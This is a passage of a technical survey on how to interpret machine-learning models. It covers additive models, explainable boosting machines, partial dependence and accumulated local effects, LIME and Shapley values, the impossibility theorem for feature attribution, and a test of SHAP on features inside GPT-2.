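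Near-duplicates are common enough for this to matter. For the four applicants in the first section, removing years reduces the explained variance by 0.5, out of a total variance of 18.5. Removing certificates doesn't reduce it at all, since no two applicants have the same number of years. Yet the manager awards 2 points per year and 3 per certificate. The zero is correct as a measure of prediction in this pool, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the manager ignores certificates.

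One remedy is to remove inputs in pairs. *iLOCO* (2025) compares the loss from removing two inputs together with the losses from removing each alone, which reveals pairs that can substitute for each other. Another remedy is to refit the model on many small random subsets of the inputs, so that some fits include only one of the duplicates. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) does this, but acknowledges that an irrelevant input can then look weakly relevant because it is correlated with a relevant one.

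Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer to divide the score by the unpredictable part of the input's variance. In a linear model this gives the squared coefficient. For the applicants' years it is 0.5/0.125 = 4, the square of 2, but for certificates it is 0/0, which is undefined. In *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), they had tried a more ambitious correction, which measures how much worse predictions would be without the input if it were independent of the others. Under the manager's rule, the values are 5 for years and 4.5 for certificates. Computing them requires ratings for combinations that nobody in the pool has, such as three years and no certificates, so an analyst with only these data must rely on the model's extrapolation. They also found that the confidence intervals for this version were wide without further assumptions. In 2023 they called correcting for correlation "a Faustian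 bargain" because it introduces other forms of bias. An analyst who can send the manager invented applications can avoid this trade-off by including the missing combinations in the next batch.

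## Curves and interaction terms in place of one coefficient

A curve can show both that an input matters and that its effect reverses, which a single number cannot do. For example, a plot of $x^2$ from −1 to 1 shows the whole effect of $x$. The methods below produce such a curve for each input, and some add a surface for each pair of inputs that interact.

### Additive models and splines

A generalised additive model, which Hastie and Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s, replaces each coefficient with a function:

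$$g(E[Y \mid X]) = \beta_0 + f_1(X_1) + \dots + f_p(X_p).$$

As before, $g$ converts the average output to the model's scale, such as log-odds. Linear regression is the special case in which every $f_j$ is a straight line.

The classic choice for $f_j$ is a spline, a curve made of simple pieces that join at points called knots. In the simplest kind that Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, describe, the curve has a height $\theta_k$ at knot $k$ and runs straight between knots. With many knots it can follow noise as well as signal, so the usual fitting procedure adds a penalty for bends to the squared error:

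$$\lambda \sum_k (\theta_{k+2} - 2\theta_{k+1} + \theta_k)^2.$$

The penalty is $4\lambda$ for heights of 0, 1 and 4, the values of $x^2$ at 0, 1 and 2, and zero for heights of 0, 2 and 4, which lie on a straight line. With equally spaced knots, a very large $\lambda$ therefore turns the model back into a linear regression. Analysts usually choose $\lambda$ by how well the curves predict cases left out of the fit.

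One way to fit several curves is to fit them in turn, each to what remains of the output after subtracting the others, until the curves stop changing. In the electricity example, an additive model fits the correct curve for temperature and a flat one for electricity use, whereas the linear regression attributed the whole effect to electricity use.

### Explainable boosting machines

Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released a version that builds its curves from decision trees instead of splines and can add functions of two inputs:

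$$g(E[Y \mid X]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(X_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(X_j, X_k).$$

They call it an explainable boosting machine. The fitting works like this:

1. Start from a constant prediction and record each case's error.
2. Fit a small tree to the errors, letting it use only the first input. Add a small fraction of the tree's output to that input's curve and update the errors.
3. Do the same for every other input in turn, and repeat the cycle many times.
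4. Keep these curves, search for the pairs of inputs that best explain the remaining errors, and fit a two-way table for each chosen pair in the same way.

The software also averages over fits to resampled data. Because each step is small, the order of the inputs hardly matters.

Trees produce flat steps, so each curve is in effect a lookup table, and a prediction is the sum of the values looked up. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, works through a prediction for a Titanic passenger, using a related model with three pair terms. The constant is −0.010, and the terms contribute 0.005 (class and sex), −2.012 (age and class) and 0.097 (sex and relatives aboard). The sum is about −1.92 in log-odds, nearly all of it from age and class, which gives a 13 per cent chance of survival. An analyst can spare readers the conversion from log-odds by using the three-piece line that Dervovic and colleagues propose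 for logistic regression. It also works for additive models with curves and needs no refitting.

A stepped curve can also show features of the data that no coefficient would reveal. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted several additive models to intensive-care records. The tree-based curve for a measure of blood oxygen showed a sharp drop in the risk of death at exactly 332. The drop appeared because staff seldom took this measurement in healthier patients, and the missing values had been filled with the average, 332. A spline could not follow the drop and underestimated the risk for patients with nearby values.

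### How close additive models come to unrestricted ones

Curves and pairs improve accuracy more on some data sets than on others. On bike rental data, Koike reports a typical error of 141.9 for linear regression, 99.8 for an explainable boosting machine without pairs, 49.4 with pairs, and 40.6 for XGBoost, which has no such restrictions. Curves alone close about two fifths of the gap between linear regression and XGBoost, and pairs close most of the rest. On a set of diabetes records, the chance of ranking a random patient above a random healthy person rises only from 0.825 with logistic regression to 0.831 with curves and pairs.

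Larger comparisons are less favourable to explainable boosting machines. The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) gives models chess-style ratings. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. After tuning, explainable boosting machines scored 1,292 and LightGBM, another unrestricted tree method, scored 1,532. LightGBM should therefore win on about 80 per cent of data sets. On the average data set, the best method's error was 14.4 per cent lower than the explainable boosting machine's and 8.3 per cent lower than LightGBM's.

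Since then, models pretrained on many other tables have overtaken LightGBM. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces an October 2026 snapshot of the same benchmark, in which LightGBM has 1,410 points and TabFM, a pretrained model in sixth place, has 1,781. Ratings from different snapshots are not comparable, but the gap between additive models and the best unrestricted ones has probably grown.

Still, additive models do not always predict much worse than more flexible models. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 data sets in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*. They found that neither method consistently performed better, though additive models held up particularly well on smaller data sets. Dimitriadis and colleagues ran a spline model with all pairwise interactions on 300 data sets, and it ranked 11th of 29 models for regression and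 7th of 32 for classification. They also removed regions from the training data and tested on those regions. The spline model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of the 22 data sets they kept for this test.

### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

An analyst who prefers an unrestricted model can fit it first and draw curves from its predictions afterwards. Friedman's partial dependence (2001) is the most common way to do so. To find the height of the curve for input $j$ at the value $v$, set that input to $v$ in every case, leave the other inputs as they are, and average the predictions:

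$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(v, x_{i,-j}).$$

Repeating this over a grid of values gives the curve. The trouble is that with correlated inputs many of the combinations cannot occur.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects to avoid this:

1. Divide the input's range into short intervals with equal numbers of cases.
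2. For each case, predict the output with the input moved to the upper end of its interval and again with it moved to the lower end, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from the bottom of the range, and shift the curve so that it averages zero.

Suppose applicants' ages run evenly from 20 to 60, and everyone's years of experience are within two years of their age minus 20. The true rating is one point per year of experience, regardless of age. A flexible model has learned this relationship wherever there are data. But for combinations more than five years away from the usual pattern, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of experience, it has no data and happens to predict 0.

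| Years of experience | Partial dependence | Accumulated local effects, started at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 30 |
| 40 | 5 | 40 |

To calculate the effect at 20 years, partial dependence sets every applicant's experience to 20 years, even for 21-year-olds. The model correctly predicts 20 for the quarter of applicants aged 35 to 45 but predicts 0 for the rest, so the average is 5. The resulting curve rises at a quarter of the true rate and turns down after 35 years of experience. Accumulated local effects change each applicant's experience by at most a year, which keeps the inputs in the range where the model is right, and recover the true rate of one point per year.

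The zero predictions are invented, but Apley found similar failures in fitted models. He generated 200 cases close to the line $x_1 = x_2$, with an output of $x_1 + x_2^2$ plus noise, fitted a neural network to them, and repeated this 50 times. The accumulated curves stayed close to the truth, but many of the partial dependence curves were useless. The networks explained about 97 per cent of the variance in held-out cases, nearly the most any model could explain. Good test accuracy doesn't rule out this failure, because no test case lies in the regions where the model goes wrong.

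Apley's accumulated local effects also take less computation than partial dependence. With $K$ grid points, they need two predictions per case, while partial dependence needs $K$. On census records of 30,162 people, accumulated local effects took about 9 seconds per curve and partial dependence about 9 minutes. The two methods gave nearly identical curves, so correlated inputs do not always distort partial dependence.

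The height of the accumulated curve has no simple meaning. Partial dependence at 30 years is the model's average prediction if everyone had 30 years of experience, and it makes sense to ask for that average because the program accepts any application. The accumulated curve, by contrast, adds up small changes for different people. Its rise between 10 and 30 years combines the effect of an extra year on predictions for 30-year-olds with its effect for 50-year-olds. If that effect depends on age, the rise may not describe the effect of 20 more years for anyone. The analyst also has to choose intervals narrow enough to avoid impossible combinations of age and experience but wide enough to contain enough cases to average.

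### Functional ANOVA and Sobol indices

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) splits any function of the inputs into a constant, a main effect for each input, an interaction for each pair, and further terms for larger groups:

$$F(X) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(X_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(X_j, X_k) + \dots$$

With independent inputs, $f_0$ is the average of $F$, and the main effect is $f_j(x_j) = E[F \mid X_j = x_j] - f_0$. This is the partial dependence curve shifted so that its average is zero. The interaction $f_{jk}$ is what remains of $E[F \mid X_j, X_k]$ after subtracting the constant and both main effects. These terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of $F$. Dividing each term's variance by the variance of $F$ gives its Sobol index.

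An input's own index is the expected share of variance lost by fixing that input, an importance measure that goes back to Pearson. Its total index adds every interaction involving that input. For independent inputs, the total index is importance by removal divided by the variance of $F$.

| Function | Independent inputs | Linear coefficients | Index of each input alone | Index of the interaction |
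|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | Evenly from −1 to 1 | 0 | 100% | none |
| $x_1x_2$ | −1 or 1, equally often | 0 and 0 | 0% | 100% |
| $x_1x_2$ | Evenly from 0 to 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 43% | 14% |

For $x^2$, the main effect is $x^2 - 1/3$, and an additive model finds it.

When the output is the product of two inputs that each take the values −1 and 1, both linear coefficients are zero. The average output is also zero at every value of either input, so both main effects are flat and an additive model without pairs does no better than the linear regression. The interaction term $f_{12} = x_1x_2$ accounts for all the variance, and each input has a total index of 100 per cent. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, make the related point that scores for single inputs cannot reveal an interaction. They apply an attribution method twice to get scores for pairs, which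 are zero whenever the model is additive; others derive pair scores from Shapley values. Pair terms, in turn, cannot reveal an interaction among three inputs. If the output is the product of three such inputs, every curve and every pair surface is flat.

### Who gets the credit when inputs are correlated

An additive model with pairwise interactions can often split the same predictions between single-input curves and interaction terms in different ways, unless a further rule fixes the split. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an output that is 1 only when two yes-or-no inputs are both 1. One description has flat curves and an interaction table with a 1 where both inputs are 1. In another, each input that is 1 adds 1, and the table subtracts 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Both describe the same function,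 although the first looks like a pure interaction and the second like two strong main effects.

Their remedy, purification, moves as much of the effect as possible into the simpler terms. It subtracts the average of each row of the pair table and adds it to the first input's curve, does the same with the columns and the second input, and repeats until every row and column averages zero. In the example, the row averages are 0 and 1/2. Once these are subtracted, the column averages are −1/4 and 1/4. After both steps, each curve rises by 1/2, and the table contains only 1/4 and −1/4. In a model of Californian house prices, the unpurified surface for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this artefact.

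The row and column averages need weights, and this is where correlated inputs make the answer a matter of convention. Take $x_1x_2$ again, now with standard normal inputs that have a correlation $\rho$. If the weights treat the inputs as independent, both main effects are zero. If they follow the actual distribution, the main effects have the form $c(x^2-1)$. The interaction has to average zero at each $x_1$, where the average of $x_1x_2$ is $\rho x_1^2$ and the average of $x_2^2 - 1$ is $\rho^2(x_1^2-1)$. This gives $c(1+\rho^2) = \rho$, so

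$$f_j(x_j) = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}\,(x_j^2 - 1).$$

Accumulated local effects give a third answer. The slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages $\rho x_1$ among cases with that $x_1$, and adding up these slopes gives $\rho(x_1^2-1)/2$. (Apley's paper omits the factor of one half.)

| Convention, with $\rho = 0.8$ | Main effect of each input |
|---|---|
| Inputs treated as independent | 0 |
| Accumulated local effects | $0.40\,(x^2-1)$ |
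| Weighted by the actual distribution | $0.49\,(x^2-1)$ |

Under the first convention the interaction accounts for all of the variance, and under the last it accounts for only 5 per cent. Both figures are correct, because when two inputs are nearly equal, their product is nearly a square, and a sum of two curves, one for each input, can reproduce most of it.

Lengerich and colleagues regard the true distribution of the data as the correct weighting, although analysts have to estimate it. In their models of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, the size of the main effects varied considerably with the weights they chose. Apley cites an argument for treating the inputs as independent instead, because this separates an input's direct effect from effects that reach the output through correlated inputs. Assuming independence seems better for a program that an analyst can query with any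 combination of inputs, while the actual distribution suits a description of the cases at hand. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that importance scores based on the two kinds of distribution often differ drastically when inputs are highly correlated, so a Sobol index for correlated inputs means little unless the analyst states which kind was used. Even then, correlated main effects share some variance that can't be assigned to either one alone, as with the job applicants in the first section.

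### What the curves cost

Curves take much longer to read than coefficients. The bike-rental data have 13 inputs, which form 78 possible pairs. By default, the software for explainable boosting machines includes up to five pairs per input, which would mean as many as 65 surfaces on top of the 13 curves. Koike argues that nobody can check so many irregular shapes against what they know, and proposes a model with 15 smooth, single-peaked surfaces. Its error on the bike data is 66.0, compared with 49.4 for the full model and 99.8 for curves without pairs. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes fitting the full model first and then letting an expert prune or extend it, accepting some loss of accuracy.

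Interaction surfaces are also easy to misread because they exclude the main effects. In Apley's census example, going from 35 to 80 working hours a week lowers the interaction term for 75-year-olds by 0.5. With the main effect of hours added, the combined effect is a rise of about 0.6, so the model still predicts a better chance of a high income for those who work longer hours.

More flexible shapes need more data, and surfaces need the most. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that some of their surfaces had pronounced structure in regions with no cases. They had set the weight of the bend penalty to zero in their model, which may have contributed. Plotting the cases on top of the surface, as they do, at least shows readers which parts to ignore.

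The analyst's choices can also change the conclusion. Chang and colleagues fitted additive models of similar accuracy to records of defendants in Florida. Race appeared to have a strong effect on reoffending in a spline model, but none in a greedy boosting machine, which always picked the most useful input next. The ordinary boosting machine, which cycles through all the inputs, did show an effect of race, though its overall loss differed from the greedy version's by only 0.5 per cent. Other inputs correlated with race could have absorbed its effect in the greedy version, so a flat curve is weak evidence that an input is irrelevant.

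When inputs nearly determine one another, curves can mislead as much as coefficients. In the example of age and experience, a model that ignores experience and predicts a rating of age minus 20 is never off by more than two points for a real applicant. Partial dependence and accumulated local effects would both correctly show that this model does not use experience, but a reader who took the curve as a fact about the ratings would wrongly conclude that experience has no effect on them.

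Even noiseless data may not determine the curves. The six applicants whose ratings were 3 points times the square of years plus 1 point per certificate are an example. Comparing applicants with equal years shows that the first and fourth certificates are each worth one point, and comparing applicants with equal certificates shows that the second year is worth nine. But going from no experience and one certificate to one year and three certificates raises the rating by 5 points, and no pair of applicants separates the effect of the year from that of the two certificates. The true split is 3 points for the year and 2 for the certificates, but an additive model fits equally well with 5 and 0, or with 7 and −2. With 7 and −2, the certificate curve dips in the middle, and a reader might conclude that the manager distrusts people with three certificates. The flexible partialling-out in the previous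 section avoided this problem only because it compared applicants with the same number of years, so it never estimated the value of the second and third certificates.

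## Local linear explanations and Shapley values

A rejected loan applicant wants to know about one decision, not about a model's behaviour over a whole population. A linear model fitted close to one case should have coefficients that show how small changes to that case affect the prediction, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. LIME and SHAP, the two best-known methods of explaining single predictions, both use linear regression, but as people usually run them, neither returns the model's slope at the case being explained.

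### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It works like this:

1. Describe the case by yes-or-no features that a person can understand, such as which words a text contains or which patches of an image are visible.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by switching off features at random, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
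3. Ask the model for its output on each copy.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth.
5. Fit a weighted linear regression of the outputs on the features, usually keeping only a few features, and report its coefficients.

In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it had classified one post largely by the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. Finding this flaw didn't require precise coefficients, because those words should not have mattered at all.

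Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained. They suggested measuring how well the regression matches the model on the altered copies and showing users the result. The features can also be unsuitable for explaining a prediction. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of visible patches can explain why.

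The bandwidth determines which points count as near. Suppose an analyst wants to explain how the manager with the 10-point bonus for more than five years of experience rated an applicant with four years. The analyst creates copies of the applicant, draws their experience from a normal distribution around four years, and fits a line to the manager's ratings of them. The bandwidth is the standard deviation of this distribution. By Stein's lemma, the line's coefficient is 10 times the density of the copies at five years. It is 0.05 points per year if the standard deviation is 0.3 years, 2.4 if it is one year, and 1.3 if it is three. The manager's rating has zero slope at four years, so the coefficient mostly reflects how many copies lie near the five-year threshold.

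### What LIME's coefficients converge to

LIME's standard software divides the range of each numerical input into bins, by default four with equal numbers of cases. For each input, a yes-or-no feature records whether a copy's value falls in the same bin as the original's, so the coefficient compares being inside that bin with being outside it.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what happens when the model is itself linear, the copies are normally distributed and their weights fall with distance. Their formula for the coefficient on input $j$ in large samples is equivalent to

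$$\beta_j = a_j\,(m_{\text{in}} - m_{\text{out}}),$$

where $a_j$ is the model's own coefficient, and $m_{\text{in}}$ and $m_{\text{out}}$ are the weighted averages of the input among copies inside and outside the bin. An input that the model ignores correctly gets zero. But the multiplier differs between inputs. For the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, they obtained coefficients of 11.4 and −4.1 with a bandwidth of 1. With a bandwidth of 0.53, the second coefficient vanished while the first did not.

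The formula can also reverse a sign. Suppose an input is standard normal with a true slope of 1, and the case is at 0.6, near the top of a bin that runs from 0 to 0.67.

| Bandwidth | LIME's coefficient |
|---|---|
| Very large | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 |

With a large bandwidth, the copies outside the bin have a lower average output than those inside. With a small bandwidth, most of the weight outside the bin falls on copies just above it, which have higher outputs, so being in the bin is associated with a lower output. A reader could easily take the coefficient of −0.25 to mean that raising the input lowers the output.

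The standard software instead measures closeness by counting how many inputs fall in a different bin from the original. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) found in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that, with this measure, the bandwidth no longer affects the coefficients of a linear model, but the number of bins can reduce them to zero. Suppose an input is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the case is at 1. With four bins, the case's bin has a mean of 2.5 and the other three average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the true slope. With five bins, the case is in the middle bin and both averages are zero, so the coefficient is zero however steep the slope.

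For non-linear models the bandwidth still matters. As the bandwidth shrinks to zero, all the coefficients do too, and some change sign on the way, as Garreau and von Luxburg observed in a model fitted to wine data. They therefore recommend a large bandwidth and find the default satisfactory. But with the default they describe, a copy that falls outside the original's bin on every input still gets about half the weight of a copy that falls inside it on every input. An input's coefficient is then roughly the model's average output when that input is inside the bin, minus its average output when the input is outside. This is a coarse version of partial dependence, and it is hardly local. Like partial dependence, it also handles correlated inputs poorly, because LIME draws each input independently.

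According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), LIME's coefficients for smooth image models resemble integrated gradients summed over each patch of the image. Integrated gradients score an input by multiplying its difference from a reference value by the model's average slope for that input along a straight line from the reference case to the actual one.

### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. The inputs are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known, and let $M$ be the number of inputs. The score of input $i$ is

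$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

To compute the Shapley value of input $i$, we reveal the inputs one at a time, record how much the output changes when input $i$ is revealed, and average that change over all possible orders.

Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its output when no input is known. A missing input must score zero. And if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are known, that input's score must not fall.

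Most models can't run with inputs missing, so the analyst has to decide what $v(S)$ means. One option is to take the missing values from a reference case, or baseline. Another is to average over their values in the data, ignoring the known inputs. A third is to average only over cases that match the known inputs. Suppose a model uses only the centimetres column in the earlier data set, which records height in both centimetres and inches. The second method gives centimetres all the credit, while the third splits it equally between the two columns, because knowing the height in inches reveals the height in centimetres.

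### Shapley values from a weighted regression

Computing the scores directly requires the output for every subset of inputs. Lundberg and Lee's method, KernelSHAP, gets the same scores from a regression. Each row of the data is a pattern $z$ of known (1) and unknown (0) inputs, its output is $v(z)$, and the fitted function is $\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$. The weight of a pattern with $|z|$ known inputs is

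$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}.$$

The weight is infinite when all or none of the inputs are known, which forces the regression to fit those two patterns exactly. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a formal proof that this regression yields the Shapley values.

If a model outputs 1 only when its three yes-or-no inputs are all 1, the Shapley scores for the case (1,1,1) are 1/3 each, measured from a reference of (0,0,0). An ordinary regression that weights all eight input patterns equally gives coefficients of 1/4 and predicts 1/2 for the case being explained, although the model outputs 1. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that other weightings also give recognisable scores. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that using LIME's exponential weights instead considerably changes how inputs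 share non-linear effects.

With 20 inputs there are more than a million patterns, so the software samples them. Sampling makes the scores noisy, but they can mislead even when every pattern is used.

### Different models with the same scores

The table shows three models with two yes-or-no inputs. Each explanation is for the case (1,1), with (0,0) as the reference.

| Model | Output with neither input | With either one alone | With both | Score of each input | Drop if one is removed |
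|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average of the two | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Suppose a model outputs 1 when two inputs are both present and 0 when neither is. An input's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the output, averaged over the two orders in which the inputs can be introduced. If both inputs are required, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If either is enough, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each value is again 1/2. More generally, if either input alone gives an output of $v$, both Shapley values are 1/2 whatever $v$ is, but removing one input lowers the output by $1-v$. The values therefore add up to the effect of removing both inputs, but they can't be used to predict the effect of removing only one.

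The coefficients of KernelSHAP's regression don't show how well the regression fits. When one input is known, it predicts an output of 1/2, which is exactly right for the average but off by 1/2 for the other two models. Reporting this error alongside the coefficients would at least show readers when the linear form does not fit.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers any attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over the reference cases. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

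The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case, and that some reference cases lie outside that neighbourhood. It further assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that combine the behaviour in question near the case with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks can do.

Now take any two ways the model might respond to the input near the case, such as rising and falling. A user looks at the score and decides which is true. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct decision among models that behave the first way, and the sensitivity the lowest among models that behave the second way. Then

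$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves a total of 1, so no rule for interpreting the score can guarantee better results than guessing.

In a model with one input, completeness makes the score equal to the output minus the reference output, so the score can't depend on the slope at the case. With a reference of 0 and a case at 1, the score is 1 both for the function $x$ and for a function that rises as $3x$ up to 1/2 and then falls as $2-x$. Raising the input to 1.1 increases the first output to 1.1 but reduces the second to 0.9. The score can also be zero when the slope isn't. For $x^2$ with a reference of −1 and a case at 1, the score is zero but the slope is 2.

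People do draw these conclusions in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

A guarantee for every model is a demanding standard, so they also looked at average performance. For functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, the explained case at $x = 1$ and suitable reference cases, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They then trained ten small neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and moved inputs by up to 10 per cent of their range. In almost all the tests, SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing at predicting whether the output would rise and whether it would change much. Slopes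 and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did on the images. The networks are now old and were small even for their time, but the theorem does not depend on their size.

The theorem doesn't rule out reliable answers to precise questions. Slopes reliably show the effect of a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, an analyst can query the model repeatedly. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the analyst wants to know whether the output stays constant or changes by 0.01 at some point as the input increases by up to 0.05. Comparing the original output with the outputs at five evenly spaced points always answers this, because if the output differs by 0.01 at one point, it must also differ at every point less than 0.01 away. The number of queries needed rises steeply with the number of inputs that can change together. In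 an example with ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues needed roughly 20,000 queries to detect such a change more than 90 per cent of the time.

### How defenders can reply

Nothing about the trained networks in the experiments made the scores reliable. Knowing more about a model might still do so in principle, because trained models are not arbitrary, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau summarise the theorem as a result about assumptions that are too general.

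Another reply is that Shapley values divide credit and were never meant to forecast the effects of changes. The uniqueness proof supports this, and the theorem does not contradict it. However, other methods have uniqueness proofs too. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) shows that several sets of conditions single out integrated gradients. The two methods can divide credit differently, so someone who wants a fair division still has to choose what counts as fair. For $x_1x_2^2$ at (1,1), with (0,0) as the reference, Shapley values give each input 1/2, while integrated gradients give 1/3 to $x_1$ and 2/3 to $x_2$.

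Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, accept this. Their July 2026 taxonomy defines a method by up to five choices: what it means for an input to be absent, the reference, the path from the reference to the case, the distribution of altered copies, and the rule for passing credit back through a network's layers. They argue that scores are meaningful only relative to these choices, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. LIME's bins and bandwidth show why such reporting is useful. But even with a complete report of the settings, a reader could not tell which of the three two-input models produced a score of 1/2. SHAP and integrated gradients both satisfy the requirements of the impossibility theorem, which limits what users can infer from the scores. Sarpong and Commey wrongly describe the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a few reasonable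 requirements at once.

Other researchers change the scores themselves. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity but drop completeness, and build the scores for a complex model from scores for simple blocks. One natural choice of block gives partial dependence. The talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) also aims to correct Shapley values rather than abandon them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single inputs fail even on very simple functions of correlated inputs, and scores groups of inputs instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated and several models fit the data equally well, no ranking of the inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

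### Interaction scores

If single scores hide interactions, an analyst can score pairs as well. For two inputs, the Shapley interaction index is

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

It is 1 if both inputs are required, 0 if the output is their average, and −1 if either input suffices, so it distinguishes the three models. With more inputs, it averages this difference over the sets of other inputs that might already be known.

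Adding the index's pair scores to ordinary Shapley values can overcount the output. If both inputs are required for an output of 1, each input scores 1/2 and the pair scores 1, for a total of 2. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar's Faith-Shap solves this by adding product terms $z_iz_j$ to KernelSHAP's regression and keeping the same weights.

| Model | Faith-Shap score of each input | Score of the pair |
|---|---|---|
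| Both required | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two | 1/2 | 0 |
| Either suffices | 1 | −1 |

These scores add up to the output and correctly predict the effect of removing one input, because a regression with four coefficients can fit all four patterns.

With more than two inputs, the fit may no longer be exact. For the model that requires three inputs, Faith-Shap gives each pair 1/2 and each single input −1/6, although no input ever lowers the output. With these scores, the predicted output after removing one input is 1/6, much closer to the true value of 0 than the 2/3 implied by ordinary Shapley values. However, the negative single scores are harder to interpret than the Shapley values. Adding a score for the triple would make the fit exact, but the number of scores grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and estimating all their scores takes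 more queries.

Different interaction scores also disagree. For $x_1x_2$ at (1,1) with a reference of (0,0), the formulas of Butler and colleagues, which use integrated gradients, assign 1/4 to each input alone and 1/2 to the pair, while Faith-Shap assigns everything to the pair. Conveniently, in Butler and colleagues' method, an input's own part and its shares of the pairs add up to its ordinary score. In a test with eight inputs, the method recovered the correct pairs and triples from 500 noisy cases. But removing either input reduces the product to zero, so the 1/4 is not what remains without the other input.

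### A test inside a language model

The same scores can describe how features inside a language model affect its behaviour. In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrote the model's internal activity as 32,768 features, few of which were active at once. They then trained probes, which are small models, to predict from these features whether a film review is positive. A linear probe was right 76 per cent of the time and a small neural network 74 per cent.

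They scored 116 features by SHAP, integrated gradients, the linear probe's weights and other methods. Then they increased each feature's activity and measured how much the language model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The table gives rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects.

| Probe and score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
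| Linear probe, SHAP | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear probe, weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural probe, SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural probe, integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |

The asterisks mark correlations that are still significant after correcting for multiple tests. For the neural probe, SHAP and the two gradient-based methods agreed with one another far better (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

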